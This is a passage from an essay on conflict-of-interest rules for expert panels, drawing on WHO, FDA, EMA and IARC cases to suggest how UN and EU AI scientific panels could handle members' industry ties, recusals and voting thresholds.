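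In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that three scientists who had helped prepare the WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs for a pandemic had received money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made such drugs. The scientists had disclosed such ties in other publications, but the WHO had not disclosed them in the guidelines. The secrecy made the discovery look worse, because outsiders could not see what the scientists had told the WHO or how its staff had dealt with it.

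An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's response. In May 2011 it reported finding no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the organisation for keeping the names secret and for failing to disclose its experts' ties in good time.

The virus had also met the WHO's published definition of a pandemic, which was based on how far it had spread and not how severe it was. A committee without industry ties could therefore have given the same advice. Much of the expense arose because governments had tied their vaccine orders to that definition.

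If the WHO had published the names and interests of its emergency committee members in June 2009, critics would still have questioned some of the appointments, but they would have had facts to argue about. The WHO has since named the members of its emergency committees. An AI panel about to decide on a halt would probably face more lobbying than the flu experts did, so secrecy would be tempting. The panel could publish its members' names and interests but wait until after the decision to reveal who drafted the finding.

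### The cost of keeping experts out

Strict rules can leave a panel short of people who understand the subject. In 2007 the US Congress ordered the FDA to grant fewer waivers to committee members with conflicts. Congress dropped the limits in 2012, after complaints that they made seats hard to fill. But Susan Wood and Jillian Mador (2013) used the agency's data to argue in *Science* that the limits had not hurt its committees. The FDA had been granting fewer waivers than the law allowed, so the limits could hardly have caused the vacancies.

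European drug companies' trade federation also fears that strict interpretations of the European Medicines Agency's policy could make shortages of experts worse, according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The companies would benefit from looser rules, but a European patients' federation has a related concern. EFA (2025) points out that there are few patient experts and that some could lose their place because they have also advised companies on what patients need.

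The two AI panels do not seem short of candidates. The UN had far more applicants than seats, and the EU filled all of its seats even though it barred employees and contractors of AI providers. But the panels may still have found too few people with recent experience of frontier models.

Loose rules also carry legal risk. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions in court if the EU's panel is not impartial. It cites a March 2024 case in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to approve a drug for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert whom the European Medicines Agency had consulted was working on a rival product. An AI laboratory could challenge a halt in the same way if a panel member had ties to one of its competitors,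 and a court could annul the halt even if the competitor had not influenced the panel's finding.

ICCL also argues that the Commission cannot manage conflicts successfully because AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks. Excluding everyone with such a connection would be safest if enough unconnected experts remained. If too few remain, a panel can give people with conflicts a smaller role.

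At IARC, an "invited specialist" is an expert who has valuable knowledge but also a conflict of interest. Invited specialists may contribute to the discussion but may not chair a meeting, draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. According to IARC, industry employees usually attend as observers, who may speak only if the chair invites them. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objects that IARC treats all experts from outside universities and research institutes as if they had conflicts of interest.

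The European Medicines Agency's "expert witnesses" have an even smaller role. They answer questions while the company is present and must leave before the committee deliberates. This role would suit an engineer from the laboratory under assessment, while a professor with a small grant might be more useful as an invited specialist. The panel could keep a written record of both experts' answers, in case members relied on them too heavily.

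Limiting an expert's role does not prevent accusations of bias. Christopher Portier attended IARC's 2015 meeting on glyphosate as an invited specialist rather than a voting member because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. He later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, and critics used this to attack the classification. Because his role had been limited, IARC could reply that he had not taken part in the evaluation.

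IARC also tries to prevent scientists from promoting their own research by requiring that a member who did not work on a study draft or review its summary. An AI panel could apply this rule to members who design tests. A member who had designed a cyberattack test could explain it, while a colleague decided how much weight to give its results.

Recusal can also have unintended effects on a vote. An alert from the EU panel needs a majority of all its members, so a recusal has the same effect as a vote against the alert unless the panel's rules of procedure prevent this. If 15 of the 60 members stepped aside because of ties to the laboratory, 31 of the remaining 45, or 69 percent, would have to vote for the alert. If 30 stepped aside, the panel could not issue one at all.

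A laboratory could take advantage of such a rule by offering computing credits to dozens of academics. This could make it harder for the panel to issue an alert about the laboratory's models, even if none of the recipients felt any loyalty to it. In some divorces, a wealthy spouse uses a similar tactic, consulting every leading lawyer in town so that none can represent the other side. The panel could guard against the laboratory's tactic by requiring a majority only of the members entitled to vote, while setting a minimum number who must take part. It could also replace recused members with people from the Commission's existing reserve list of qualified candidates.
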